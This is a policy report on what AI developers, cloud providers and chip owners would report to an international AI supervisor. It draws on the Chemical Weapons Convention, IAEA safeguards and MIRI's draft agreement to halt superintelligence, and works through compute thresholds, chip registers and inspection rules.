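# What AI developers, cloud providers and chip owners would have to report to an international supervisory body

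## The firms, the reports and the missing supervisor

An international supervisory body for artificial intelligence would have the power to receive reports about large AI systems and to check whether the firms behind them keep to agreed rules. Firms might report to it directly or through their governments, and some proposals would have it supervise the Internet as well. No such body exists, though many proposals do. Under a chemical weapons treaty, governments already collect declarations from private firms and pass them on, and a growing number of national and European laws make AI firms report at home.

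*International AI Institutions*, a literature review, covers forty-nine proposals for new AI institutions, from scientific panels to bodies that would enforce restrictions. Far less has been put into practice. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, found some early international work on norms and standards but little oversight or certification. Three years later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still described the international proposals for governing computing power as concepts or early negotiations. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), a study of AI and international law, found no political appetite for anything as elaborate as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. That is probably too pessimistic now, because in September 2026 a mostly European group of governments proposed exploring a new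 AI institution, according to Komaitis (2026) in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*.

### Who knows what

This report uses an invented project as a running example. A developer trains a large model on 120,000 rented AI chips, which are processors designed or mainly used for training and running such models. The training run (the computation that produces the model from data) lasts 100 days. A cloud provider runs the data centre and rents out its computing power, while a separate leasing company owns the chips.

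The developer knows the model because its staff chose the training data, watched the training run, tested the result for dangerous abilities and decided what to do with it. Of the three firms, it is the only one worth asking if a supervisor wants to learn whether a model can help someone break into a power grid.

The cloud provider knows its customer through a contract and a payment record, and it can count how many chips the customer used and for how many hours. It can often tell a months-long training run from a chatbot answering the public, because the two load the machines differently. It generally can't tell what the finished model can do.

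The chip owner knows how many chips it has, their serial numbers, which building they are in and who leases them, but it may never have heard of the developer using them. A supervisor could still use a list of chip locations to find a large computing cluster (chips linked closely enough to work on one task) that nobody else has reported.

One company often has two or all three of these roles. Google, for instance, trains models on its own chips in its own data centres. When such a company files all three reports, comparing them loses most of its value because they come from the same source.

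### Counting the computation

In many proposals, the amount of computing triggers the duty to report. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. The total number of FLOP measures how much computing went into training a model. FLOP/s, which people often confuse with FLOP, means operations per second and measures how fast a chip or cluster can compute.

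Each chip in the running example has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, a million billion operations per second. The total for the project then follows in four steps:

- All the chips together have a peak speed of 120,000 × 10^15 = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s.
- Chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. At 40% utilisation the cluster really computes at 1.2 × 10^20 × 0.4 = 4.8 × 10^19 FLOP/s.
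- The run lasts 100 days of 86,400 seconds each, which makes 8.64 million seconds.
- The total is 4.8 × 10^19 × 8.64 × 10^6, or about 4.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

A compute threshold is an amount of FLOP or FLOP/s above which a legal duty begins. If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP, the running example would pass it on day 25, with three quarters of the run still to go. It therefore matters whether the law requires the report before training starts, when the authority has to rely on the developer's forecast, or only once the total has passed the threshold. A threshold in FLOP/s applies to a cluster's capacity, so the duty can fall on the cloud provider or chip owner when the machines are installed, before any training begins.

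One treaty can also use several thresholds for different purposes. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes a "Danger Threshold", above which states would have to regulate developers, and a higher "Moratorium Threshold", which nobody would be allowed to cross.

The arithmetic has a soft spot, which is utilisation. Chip numbers and days are easy to count from outside, whereas the 40% comes from the developer. Still, the outside numbers set a ceiling. The cloud provider's records would show 288 million chip-hours, and at full speed those come to about 1.04 × 10^27 FLOP. A developer that wanted to stay under 10^26 on paper would therefore have to maintain that its chips had idled along at less than a tenth of their peak for 100 days. A supervisor could reasonably find that hard to believe. (A threshold also has to specify the type of number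 it counts, because chips work faster on less precise ones.)

A deeper problem is that FLOP are a stand-in for what people worry about, which is what the model can do. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the compute cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. To the extent that this comes from better methods and not just cheaper chips, a fixed threshold will let through increasingly capable models. The Miotti and Wasil draft has an article on revising the thresholds, and any serious scheme would seem to need one.

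### Four duties

The law must also specify what firms over the threshold have to do. The possible duties fall into four increasingly strict kinds.

Record-keeping is the mildest duty. The cloud provider in the running example would record who rented the 120,000 chips and for how long, keep the file for some years, and produce it only if an official asked, so possibly nobody would ever read it. A know-your-customer rule, familiar from banking, is a duty of this kind because it requires the provider to verify who its customers are and keep records of them.

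Notification means telling an authority that something is planned or has happened. The developer gives notice that it will start a run of about 4.1 × 10^26 FLOP on a given date, and then starts without needing anyone's consent. The authority learns of the project in time to ask questions, but can't stop the run unless it has some other power.

Under a licence, the developer must apply, supply whatever evidence the authority demands, and wait for approval before it begins training (or releases the model, if the licence covers release). A slow authority would miss its chance to act under notification, but under a licence it leaves the developer with 120,000 expensive chips sitting idle until it decides.

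Inspection brings officials into the building, where they can count chips, read logs and question staff. It ranks highest because every other duty can rely entirely on the firm's own word. A developer could, for example, get a licence on the strength of test results that no outsider had reproduced. The ranking is rough, since a refused licence ends the project and could easily hurt the firm more than an inspection would. Ho and colleagues group audits, evaluations, certificates and licences under monitoring compliance, which is fine for a survey of institutions, but the differences between them matter to a firm.

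### Two routes to an international body

On the direct route, the developer reports straight to the international body. Treaties ordinarily bind states, so a firm's duty to an international organisation needs another legal basis, which a contract can supply. Bayer, in *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes*, points to the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which coordinates the Internet's domain names through private contracts. But a firm can decline to sign unless signing gets it something it can't do without. ICANN offers a place in the one domain name system that everybody uses, and an AI supervisor would have to find an equivalent.

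On the indirect route, a state joins a treaty and passes a law requiring firms to report to a national authority, which forwards the reports to the international body in full or in summary. Chemical declarations are handled this way. The national authority can enforce reporting through courts and fines, and firms already know how to deal with their own governments. But the international body sees only what the government forwards, and a government that regards its leading AI developer as a national asset has reason to forward less.

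In the running example, if the developer, the data centre and the leasing company are in three different countries, the indirect route produces three filings with three national authorities, perhaps in three formats. No single national authority can see the whole project, but the international body could if the reports included something to match them by, such as chip serial numbers or a common project number.

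### What the Internet's institutions do

ICANN, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) help govern the Internet, but none of them supervises AI firms. ICANN deals with domain names and works with the regional registries that coordinate numerical Internet addresses. The ITU, a UN agency with 194 member states, coordinates radio spectrum and satellite orbits and sets technical standards, as its *Geneva Digital Week unites the world to harness AI for humanity* describes. The IGF is a UN meeting place where governments, companies, engineers and campaigners discuss Internet policy. The UN General Assembly has made it permanent, but DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026), a review from the registry for Germany's .de domain, describes it as "not being a negotiating body". In the running example, nobody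 would have to report the training to any of these bodies at any stage from the first chip to the finished model.

The ITU may be the best candidate for a bigger role because its members are states, but it is unlikely to acquire inspectors soon. At its conference in Doha in November 2026, governments agreed to advance AI standards for security and interoperability, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. Setting a standard is much less than checking who follows it, however, and the members disagree about how far the ITU's role in the Internet should go. Before the conference, the Council of the European Union's *EU Lines to Take in view of the ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026* (2026) opposed any substantive revision of the ITU's telecommunications treaty and insisted that the agency stay within its mandate. On AI, the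 Council supported continued work with other UN agencies on beneficial uses.

Internet and AI specialists also have surprisingly little contact with each other. DENIC reports that the only Internet expert on the UN's new 40-member scientific panel on AI is a co-chair with a background in the IGF's leadership. A European forum has proposed that the panel and the IGF's advisory group exchange non-voting liaisons, and the proposal was still under discussion in mid-2026.

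This stems from a disagreement about whether the Internet is a useful precedent. DENIC describes one camp, mostly Internet people, who think the principles of Internet governance largely carry over to AI. The other camp replies that the Internet's critical resources are names and addresses, which somebody must coordinate, whereas AI's are data and algorithms, which elude global coordination. That reply seems right about data and algorithms, but it leaves out chips, which can be counted and which make compute thresholds look workable.

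Komaitis draws a different lesson from the Internet, one that counts against having a single supervisor. After the Morris worm disrupted much of the Internet in 1988, no global security authority took charge. Response teams formed in many countries and sectors, and from 1990 a forum called FIRST connected them. Komaitis wants AI institutes in many countries to test models and investigate incidents, with common reporting standards so that countries can share results. Otherwise, Komaitis warns, governments will depend on the companies for the evidence they need to regulate them. The worry is reasonable, but Komaitis also says that AI's infrastructure is far more concentrated than the Internet's. For reporting duties, that concentration favors a single supervisor, because if only a few firms can afford a project like the running example, one office could handle their filings.

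### One body for both?

Nobody seems to have published a detailed plan for one organisation that would supervise both the Internet and AI firms, though a few proposals come close.

The closest proposal is the International Data-Based Systems Agency (IDA), a UN agency that the ethicist Peter Kirchschlaeger has proposed on the model of the IAEA. It would supervise AI, which he calls "data-based systems", and serve as a platform for wider cooperation on digital transformation. *The 30 IDA-Principles*, the appendix that lists its powers, includes all four duties. IDA could request operating records and require firms to report on how they design, produce and deploy their systems, with regard to human rights, peace and sustainability. Under each binding treaty, states and firms would also report every year to a committee of independent experts. Developers would have to apply for approval before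 starting a research project. Software could do the first assessment, but humans would decide. Inspectors would have access to all places, data and relevant staff at all times. A firm that failed to correct a breach could face penalties including fines set as a percentage of pre-tax profit, suspension from membership, and a call to disconnect the system.

This is a strong form of the direct route, since companies could join IDA as members by ratifying its statute. The appendix doesn't specify what would bind a company that stayed out. It also has no compute threshold. Read literally, it would require both the developer in the running example and a student improving a spam filter to get approval for their projects, and the agency would spend most of its time on minor projects like the student's.

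*Towards an Open Transnational Constituent Assembly for AI and Digital Communications* (Guerreschi, 2023) combines the two fields in one plan, but divides the work among three new organisations: a global AI laboratory, an AI safety body and a body to certify secure computer systems. The plan describes at length how states should convene to found these organisations, but includes no reporting duties for firms.

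Bayer proposes that a new international organisation register or license the application programming interfaces (APIs) of high-risk models. An API is a connection, controlled by the developer, through which outside software usually reaches a powerful model. The proposal would also ask ICANN to help create a special Internet domain, .aiapi, that all these APIs would have to use. A developer that broke the rules could lose its registration or its access keys, or be put on a public list of offenders, with no need for a court or a treaty. Bayer concedes that the scheme would miss models in private, closed systems. This gap is especially large for training runs. If the developer in the running example kept its finished model for its own researchers, there would be no public API to register, and the registry would have no record of the 4.1 × 10^26 FLOP used in training.

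## How chemical firms report under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Since 1997, private chemical plants have reported through their governments to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international inspectorate in The Hague. The OPCW operates under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 member states. The convention bans chemical weapons, but it can't ban the chemicals used to make them, because industry needs many of them for products such as ink and plastics. Governments therefore declare who makes and uses these chemicals, and OPCW inspectors visit some of the plants. This is the existing system closest to what the AI proposals describe.

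### The schedules and their thresholds

The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. The OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025) summarises the criteria. Schedule 1 chemicals, such as nerve agents, have little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 chemicals can go into weapons but have some legitimate uses, and industry doesn't make them in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 chemicals can also go into weapons, but industry makes them in bulk. A fourth group covers plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals, because such plants might be able to switch to making more dangerous ones.

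The thresholds below are annual amounts from the treaty's text, the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*.

| Chemicals | Governments must declare a site that | Routine inspections cover a site that |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | makes any, except laboratories making under 100 g for research or medicine | falls under the duty to declare |
| Schedule 2 | makes, processes or uses more than 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | makes, processes or uses more than 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
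| Schedule 3 | makes more than 30 tonnes | makes more than 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | makes more than 200 tonnes in all, or has a plant making more than 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | makes more than 200 tonnes in all, or has a plant making more than 200 tonnes of one that contains those elements |

For Schedule 2 chemicals, the inspection threshold is ten times the declaration threshold, so some plants file declarations every year without qualifying for a routine inspection. An AI treaty could likewise require reports at one amount of FLOP, with inspections only at ten times that amount. The Schedule 2 thresholds apply to each of the previous three years and the coming one, so a plant can't drop out of the system by pausing for a year.

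### One declaration, from plant to inspectorate

A hypothetical British ink maker uses 12 tonnes a year of thiodiglycol, a Schedule 2 solvent that can also be used to make mustard gas. The declaration threshold for this chemical is one tonne a year, and the inspection threshold is ten.

The ink maker reports indirectly, through its national authority. In Britain, that authority is an office in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. According to the department's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), the office collects information from about 350 organisations a year through a secure online database and sends the results to The Hague over the OPCW's secure system.

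The declaration gives the site's name and address and the company that owns or operates it. For the plant inside the site that handles thiodiglycol, it gives the building, the main activities, any production capacity, and whether the plant also does other work. It also gives the chemical's name, formula and registry number, the tonnes that the site made, processed, used, imported and exported in the past year, and the purpose. A firm that uses the chemical on site has to specify the type of product, and one that exports it has to name the countries. The form is designed for sites where one company is in charge, so it wouldn't work for the running example, where three firms each have a different part of the information.

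Declarations of past activity are due within 90 days after the year ends, by about 31 March. Plans for the coming year are due 60 days before it starts for Schedules 2 and 3, and 90 days before for Schedule 1. If the ink maker later plans extra work with thiodiglycol, the government has to declare it at least five days before the work begins. A new Schedule 1 facility requires 180 days' notice.

Britain's national authority collects more information from firms than it passes on to the OPCW. It sets no minimum quantity for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, so even firms with tiny amounts must report, and it adds up their figures into national totals for the OPCW. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, 253 organisations filed such figures in 2025, while only nine filed as Schedule 2 sites and 66 as makers of unlisted organic chemicals. A national AI authority could likewise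 require reports on small computing clusters and forward only their combined capacity.

Governments often file their declarations late. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 66 states that had activities to declare and filed for 2025 by the deadline. For 2024, 69 filed on time and 21 filed late. Belgium filed a day late, and Kuwait filed on 30 March 2026, almost a year after the deadline. Governments that expect to be late are supposed to tell the OPCW as early as they can, and three did so in 2026.

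A yearly reporting calendar suits chemical plants, which tend to do much the same thing every year, but it works badly for AI. If the developer in the running example started training on 1 January 2027, it would finish on 10 April, but its declaration of past activity would not be due until the end of March 2028. By then, the model could have been on sale for most of a year. The advance declaration, due at the start of November 2026, would help only if the developer had settled its plans by then. The five-day rule is probably the one worth copying for AI.

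### How inspections follow

The ink maker's 12 tonnes are above the inspection threshold. The OPCW's staff, the Technical Secretariat, choose which Schedule 2 sites to inspect by risk, which depends on how toxic the chemicals are, how much the site stores and how easily the plant could be converted to make weapons. They must keep the timing unpredictable. For Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals, they pick sites at random, with weights for geographical balance and for what they know about each site. None of these sites gets more than two routine inspections a year.

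The OPCW rules also cap the combined number of inspections a country can receive each year for Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals. The cap is three plus 5% of the country's declared sites, or 20, whichever is lower. A country with 100 such sites can receive eight inspections a year. For a country with 1,000 sites, the formula gives 53, so the limit of 20 applies and the average site is inspected at most once every fifty years. Under an AI treaty with the same cap, inspectors would visit the smallest share of sites in the countries with the most data centres.

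The British government would get at least 48 hours' notice of a visit to the ink factory, and the inspectors could stay for up to 96 hours. For Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals, the notice is 120 hours and the visit lasts at most 24 hours. The two sides can agree to extend any inspection.

Inside the factory, inspectors can follow the thiodiglycol from the delivery area through the storage tanks and feed lines to the waste treatment. They can see the control equipment and the outside of the reaction vessels. They check records to make sure nobody has diverted any of the chemical, and take samples to look for undeclared scheduled chemicals. Above all, they want to confirm that the factory isn't making any Schedule 1 chemicals. At sites that make Schedule 3 or unlisted chemicals, inspectors have weaker rights and see records only if they and the government agree that it would help.

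The OPCW (2025) reported 200 industry inspections in 2024: 11 for Schedule 1, 42 for Schedule 2, 10 for Schedule 3 and 137 for unlisted chemicals. They took 2,223 inspector days, or about 11 per inspection. India (2025) told the member states' annual conference that 241 inspections a year had been normal before the COVID-19 pandemic, and that only 210 were planned for 2026. The UK government's *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties* welcomed a budget that restores the number to 241 in 2027. If a few dozen data centres could host a project like the running example, even 200 inspections a year would be enough to visit each of them several times.

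Routine industry inspectors go only to sites that governments have declared. For other sites, the treaty provides challenge inspections, in which one member state demands a short-notice visit to a site in another. Only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can block the inspection, and the inspected state may learn the location only 12 hours before the team arrives in the country. According to the OPCW, no state had requested a challenge inspection by October 2025. Presumably governments see too much risk in making the accusation, particularly if the inspectors might find nothing.

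Syria is the worst case so far. It joined in 2013 and declared a stockpile of chemical weapons, under a different part of the treaty from the industry rules. The OPCW verified the destruction of everything Syria had declared, but the declaration was incomplete. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports that 19 of the 26 problems staff had found in Syria's declarations were still open, and that more than 100 locations may have been involved in the weapons programme. Inspectors had visited 20 locations since March 2025, after the Assad government fell. On allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan, the Director-General told the Council that the Secretariat "has no authority to act on its own initiative". An AI supervisor with the same powers would be good at catching arithmetic errors in a developer's reports but would struggle to find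 a data centre that a government wanted to hide.

### Penalties for firms

The OPCW can't fine firms, so penalties come from national law. Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 obliges companies, universities and individuals to supply the required information and to let OPCW inspectors in. Most chemicals need no licence, but anyone who wants to make, keep or use the most dangerous ones, listed in Schedule 1, generally does need one. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero issued licences to 11 organisations in 2025, only two of which may produce the chemicals.

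The 1998 US law implementing the convention set maximum civil penalties of $25,000 for obstructing an inspection and $5,000 for failing to keep records or file a report, before later adjustments for inflation. Knowing violations could also lead to up to a year in prison. Fines of this size might worry a small chemical firm, but if AI chips rent for $2 an hour each, the developer in the running example spends $5,000 on them every 75 seconds. To deter an AI firm, the law would need far larger fines or a different penalty, such as loss of access to chips.

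### Trade secrets

The ink maker's competitors would like to know how much solvent it uses and for which products. The treaty has a confidentiality annex to protect such information. Under the OPCW's rules, its staff may request only the minimum they need and must treat as confidential whatever the government concerned marks as confidential. They see this information on a need-to-know basis and sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave.

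During an inspection, the government can point out equipment or documents that it considers sensitive and unrelated to it. Inspectors may not record what they learn about matters unrelated to the inspection. Sensitive plans and photographs can stay locked up at the factory. The inspection report may contain only facts relevant to compliance.

Other governments can ask for the list of declared sites, but they get less information than the OPCW does. They would see the ink maker's name, address and main activities, and that it uses thiodiglycol, but not the quantity or purpose. For Schedule 3 chemicals, even the OPCW gets only a range for each site's production, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes. An AI declaration could also use ranges. Declaring "between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP" would show that the running example is above a threshold without revealing how efficiently the developer uses its chips.

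These rules protect governments better than firms. The government decides what to mark as confidential, and the OPCW isn't liable if its staff leak a secret, although the Director-General must punish them and can waive their legal immunity in serious cases. By contrast, when one country that had declared chemical weapons wanted its name protected, the OPCW's report on 2024 called it only "a State Party".

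A leak could hurt an AI developer much more than a chemical firm. Someone who learns the ink maker's quantities still has to build a factory, whereas a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are the product itself. It would be better for an AI inspectorate never to hold the weights, and it can check how much computing a developer used without them.

### Nuclear safeguards

The other precedent that AI proposals often cite is the IAEA's nuclear safeguards system. In both systems, states formally make the declarations. But a chemical declaration mainly describes what plants do, while a nuclear one is part of a running account of the material. The state tracks its uranium and plutonium at each plant, and IAEA inspectors check whether all of it is accounted for.

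Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg. It should have 520 kg left. If inspectors measure 515 kg, the missing 5 kg could be measurement error, or somebody could have taken it. The IAEA uses 8 kg of plutonium as about the amount from which a state could make one bomb, so even an error of 1 or 2% matters at a plant of this size. It would be hard to keep such strict accounts for industrial chemicals, which plants handle in thousands of tonnes and turn into other products.

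### Does the comparison hold for AI?

People can weigh uranium and chemicals. If three of the ink maker's 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol go to a weapons laboratory, the factory has three tonnes less. But a trained model is a set of files that a thief can copy without changing the originals, so an inventory of models would not reveal the theft.

The second objection is that the same chips can train a harmless model or a dangerous one. This alone doesn't set AI apart, because thiodiglycol also has both harmless and dangerous uses, and most industry inspections in 2024 were for unlisted chemicals. The main difference is the evidence an inspector can find. Traces of a nerve agent in a pipe are strong evidence that a plant has broken the rules, but a chip keeps no comparable trace of what it computed last month. Inspectors of AI firms would have to rely much more on logs and records, which the firms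 themselves usually keep.

There is a good reply to the first objection, which is that a supervisor can count chips instead of models. The leasing company in the running example could keep an account of the nuclear kind for its chips. It would start with 120,000 chips, add deliveries, subtract sales and scrapped units, and let inspectors compare the result with what is in the racks. (How inspectors could do this reliably is a technical question of its own.)

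Chip accounts could also tolerate larger errors than plutonium accounts. If 5,000 chips were missing, about 4% of the total, they would compute 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s at 40% utilisation and need about 19 months to reach 10^26 FLOP. An inspector who missed such a gap at one data centre would have time to find it at the next count, although similar gaps at twenty data centres would add up to a serious cluster.

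It seems sensible to borrow from both precedents, with the chip owner keeping nuclear-style accounts and the developer declaring quantity and purpose, as chemical firms do. This would cover training much better than the use of finished models, because running one copy of a model takes far fewer chips than training it did, and a stolen copy could run on a cluster too small to require declaration.

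## The MIRI draft agreement to halt superintelligence

The Chemical Weapons Convention leaves industry free to use most chemicals as long as governments account for them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research organisation, proposes much stricter rules for AI because it expects that building superhuman AI with present methods would most likely cause a catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen draft articles and a commentary, and MIRI's *Summary* condensed the articles in May 2026. The agreement would ban the biggest training runs, require licences for medium-sized ones and make governments account for most of the world's AI chips.

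The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model for that, so the rules instead set limits on how much computing a project uses. Any unauthorised project above the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended.

Almost every duty in the draft falls on states. The agreement would bind companies only through national law, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention binds American chemical companies through a 1998 US law.

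### Two governments and a technical body

The states that sign would form a coalition with an Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body. The council would at first have two members, the United States and China, and would act only when both agree. It would set policy, fund the coalition's regular budget and appoint the technical body's Director-General for a four-year term.

The technical body receives the reports and has separate divisions for tracking chips, checking what chips are doing, controlling research and collecting information from governments. It can also propose new thresholds, which either council member can veto. If waiting would be a security risk, the Director-General can change a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. A legal project could therefore become illegal overnight, and national laws would have to adopt the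 new threshold without a vote in parliament.

### Reports on training runs

Article IV bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP, a low limit that the draft calls the Strict Threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times as much for its V3 model, and Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Companies could keep running those models but could not train them much further, because the draft caps post-training (additional training of a finished model) at 10^23 FLOP. Many of the older models are available for anyone to download and cannot be recalled, but large modifications to them still take a lot of computing.

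Training runs below 10^22 FLOP, the Monitored Threshold, need no report or approval. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the state must report each one to the technical body before it starts. The report contains all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP, and the technical body can ask for more. Its staff can read the code and data at the training site or over a secure connection. If the state gives them too little access, the technical body may refuse the run.

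Under the draft, the FLOP estimate is the number of operations performed or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher. This stops a developer from shrinking its total by choosing a favourable number format.

National law would have to require the developer to file the report with its own government, early enough for the government to forward it, since the draft requires only that the report arrive before training. The law would also have to let the government show a private company's code to foreign officials. The article includes no penalties for a developer that conceals a training run, so national law would have to set those too.

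After reporting, a developer still needs approval before it can start training. Inspectors from the United States and China must be present at the training facility, check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, and approve the training in writing. Either country can refuse or demand changes. A Japanese developer would therefore need the consent of two foreign governments, even if its own had no objection. The draft sets no deadline for their answer, and only states can raise a dispute, so a developer kept waiting would have to persuade its government to raise one.

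The queue for approval could be long, because sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common AI chip, can reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week. MIRI compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory, so American and Chinese inspectors would have to visit many campuses. The technical body could shorten the queue by presuming approval for safe activities such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, and could even allow some of these above 10^24 FLOP, subject to the council's veto.

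Once training begins, the technical body can ask for the finished model and for checkpoints, which are copies saved at intermediate stages. It can test them for dangerous abilities and use the results to revise the thresholds. The developer may make small changes to its procedure if the technical body approved them beforehand, and it must report each one. If monitoring finds "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the technical body can order a pause in one run or a whole class of runs until it considers them safe.

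National law would have to let a court enforce that order against the developer, preferably within hours. The duty to supply checkpoints is harder to defend. A checkpoint contains the model's weights, which could be stolen, so the technical body would be safer without them. The ban on training above 10^24 FLOP limits the damage from a theft, since the body would hold only models that are small by current standards. Even so, inspectors could run most of their tests at the developer's site and leave the files there.

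A government that discovers a run above the thresholds must report it to the technical body and halt it. To find one inside a private company, the government would need powers to search data centres and demand records.

### Registers of chips

The chip rules apply to any cluster with more computing speed than 16 H100s (about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s) or more memory (1,280 gigabytes). This threshold is much lower than the precedents might suggest, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips count together if they are in the same place, have fast enough connections between them, or work jointly on one task, so an owner can't avoid the rules by spreading a cluster over several rooms.

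Within 120 days after the agreement takes effect, each state must find all these clusters in its territory, list them and bring them into facilities it has declared to the technical body. It also files a register of the chips that gives their location, type, number, serial numbers and connections, and updates it at least every 90 days. Large data centres can stay where they are and remain privately owned. The owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely.

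The state can't compile a register of covered clusters without the firms' help. Scher and colleagues suggest requiring everyone who has a covered cluster to declare it, and officials could compare these declarations with chipmakers' sales records. A national law would have to specify whether the cloud provider, the chip owner or both must file. It would also have to let the state move other people's property, which in the United States could require compensation under the Fifth Amendment.

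The 120-day deadline looks unrealistic even on the drafters' own figures. The schedule in an appendix puts clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. It allows two years to find the remaining clusters, many of them in universities and small companies. Many governments would probably miss the deadline, and so break the agreement in its first year, even if they hid nothing.

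After that, a state must give 14 days' notice before anyone transfers AI chips, at home or abroad, and wait for the technical body to approve. Inspectors can watch the transfer. The leasing company in the running example would need a law specifying whom to notify and what happens to a sale contract if the body doesn't approve. Article V also seems to cover a shop that sells a single AI chip, although according to the commentary the draft does not require every loose chip to be registered. Somebody would have to settle whether Article V covers such sales before the agreement took effect.

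Owners would have to keep counting broken and surplus chips as working chips until they destroy them under supervision and the technical body receives a destruction certificate. Otherwise, a company could write off 5,000 working chips as scrap and ship them elsewhere. National law would have to bar owners from discarding chips or selling them for parts without permission.

Monitoring would cover AI chips from the production of processors and their memory through testing, packaging, sale and installation. If the technical body couldn't track a factory's chips, the state would have to halt production there. Member states could normally sell chips to each other but not to non-members. Each sale of chipmaking equipment between members would need the council's consent, because a country could stockpile machines and then leave the agreement. The council could also cap how many AI chips the world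 makes in a year.

These duties would fall on very few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors for them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of a machine needed to make those processors. Taiwan probably couldn't sign the agreement, but it already accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. Scher and colleagues propose something similar for chips.

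The technical body can choose among several ways to check clusters in use, including a declaration by the operator of what the chips have been computing. This declaration is one of the few reports by firms themselves that the draft mentions. If no method gives enough assurance, the chips must be switched off.

### Research, secrets and informants

Training limits would become less effective if researchers kept finding ways to do more with less computing. Article VIII therefore restricts research that would significantly advance general-purpose AI towards superintelligence or sharply reduce the computing it needs. The restrictions also cover training spread over many small sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. The technical body sorts this research into two classes, Banned and Controlled.

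Controlled research creates a continuing duty to report. States must monitor it and make it available to the technical body for review, so national law would have to specify which experiments a laboratory submits and when. People could also discover a banned method by accident, so each state must set up a secure channel for reporting such discoveries. The draft does require penalties here, and each state must have an agency that can punish researchers and organisations severely enough to deter them.

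The technical body would also keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields. It could arrange interviews with them, track where they work and place American and Chinese auditors inside selected organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff in total, which is few enough to make this conceivable.

Employees who know of hidden chips or illegal training may report them to the technical body or a government, but are not required to. States must void secrecy contracts that would stop them from reporting, prevent retaliation and offer them asylum. Most countries would need to change their employment law.

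The draft agreement protects trade secrets only in part. The technical body must log who looks at training data and prevent leaks, and inspectors may not take data or storage devices away from a training site. But the technical body must also pass on everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. A French developer's report would reach the governments of the two countries where its strongest competitors are based. Companies outside those two countries would have good reason to lobby their governments not to join.

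### The earlier drafts

An earlier version of the agreement, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues superintelligence would lead to human extinction. That version has the same training thresholds and 120-day deadline, but a different kind of supervisor. The 2023 draft for a global compute cap is shorter and leaves much more undecided.

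| | Compute cap (2023) | Book version | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on training above | 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for post-training | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for post-training |
| Oversight above | 10^21 FLOP, by national regulators | 10^22 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
| Supervisor | An agency for states to negotiate later | An agency with a 15-member council that votes by majority | A technical body under the United States and China |
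| Approval of a permitted run | Left to national rules | Automatic after 30 days' silence, unless the agency takes more time | Written consent of American and Chinese inspectors |
| Who sees a training report | Not specified | The agency, unless it finds a violation | The technical body, the United States and China |
| Chip reports | Amount and location of "large concentrations" | Detailed register, updated every 90 days | Detailed register, updated every 90 days |

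The book version resembles the chemical weapons inspectorate, with a conference where every member state has a vote. Its council has seats for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. It would be easier for developers to comply with, because it has no list of approved techniques and reports stay with the agency. But it restricts research far more broadly, including any improvement in how efficiently people can use frontier AI methods and all work on AI other than machine learning. The November text narrows these restrictions and exempts research on specific applications.

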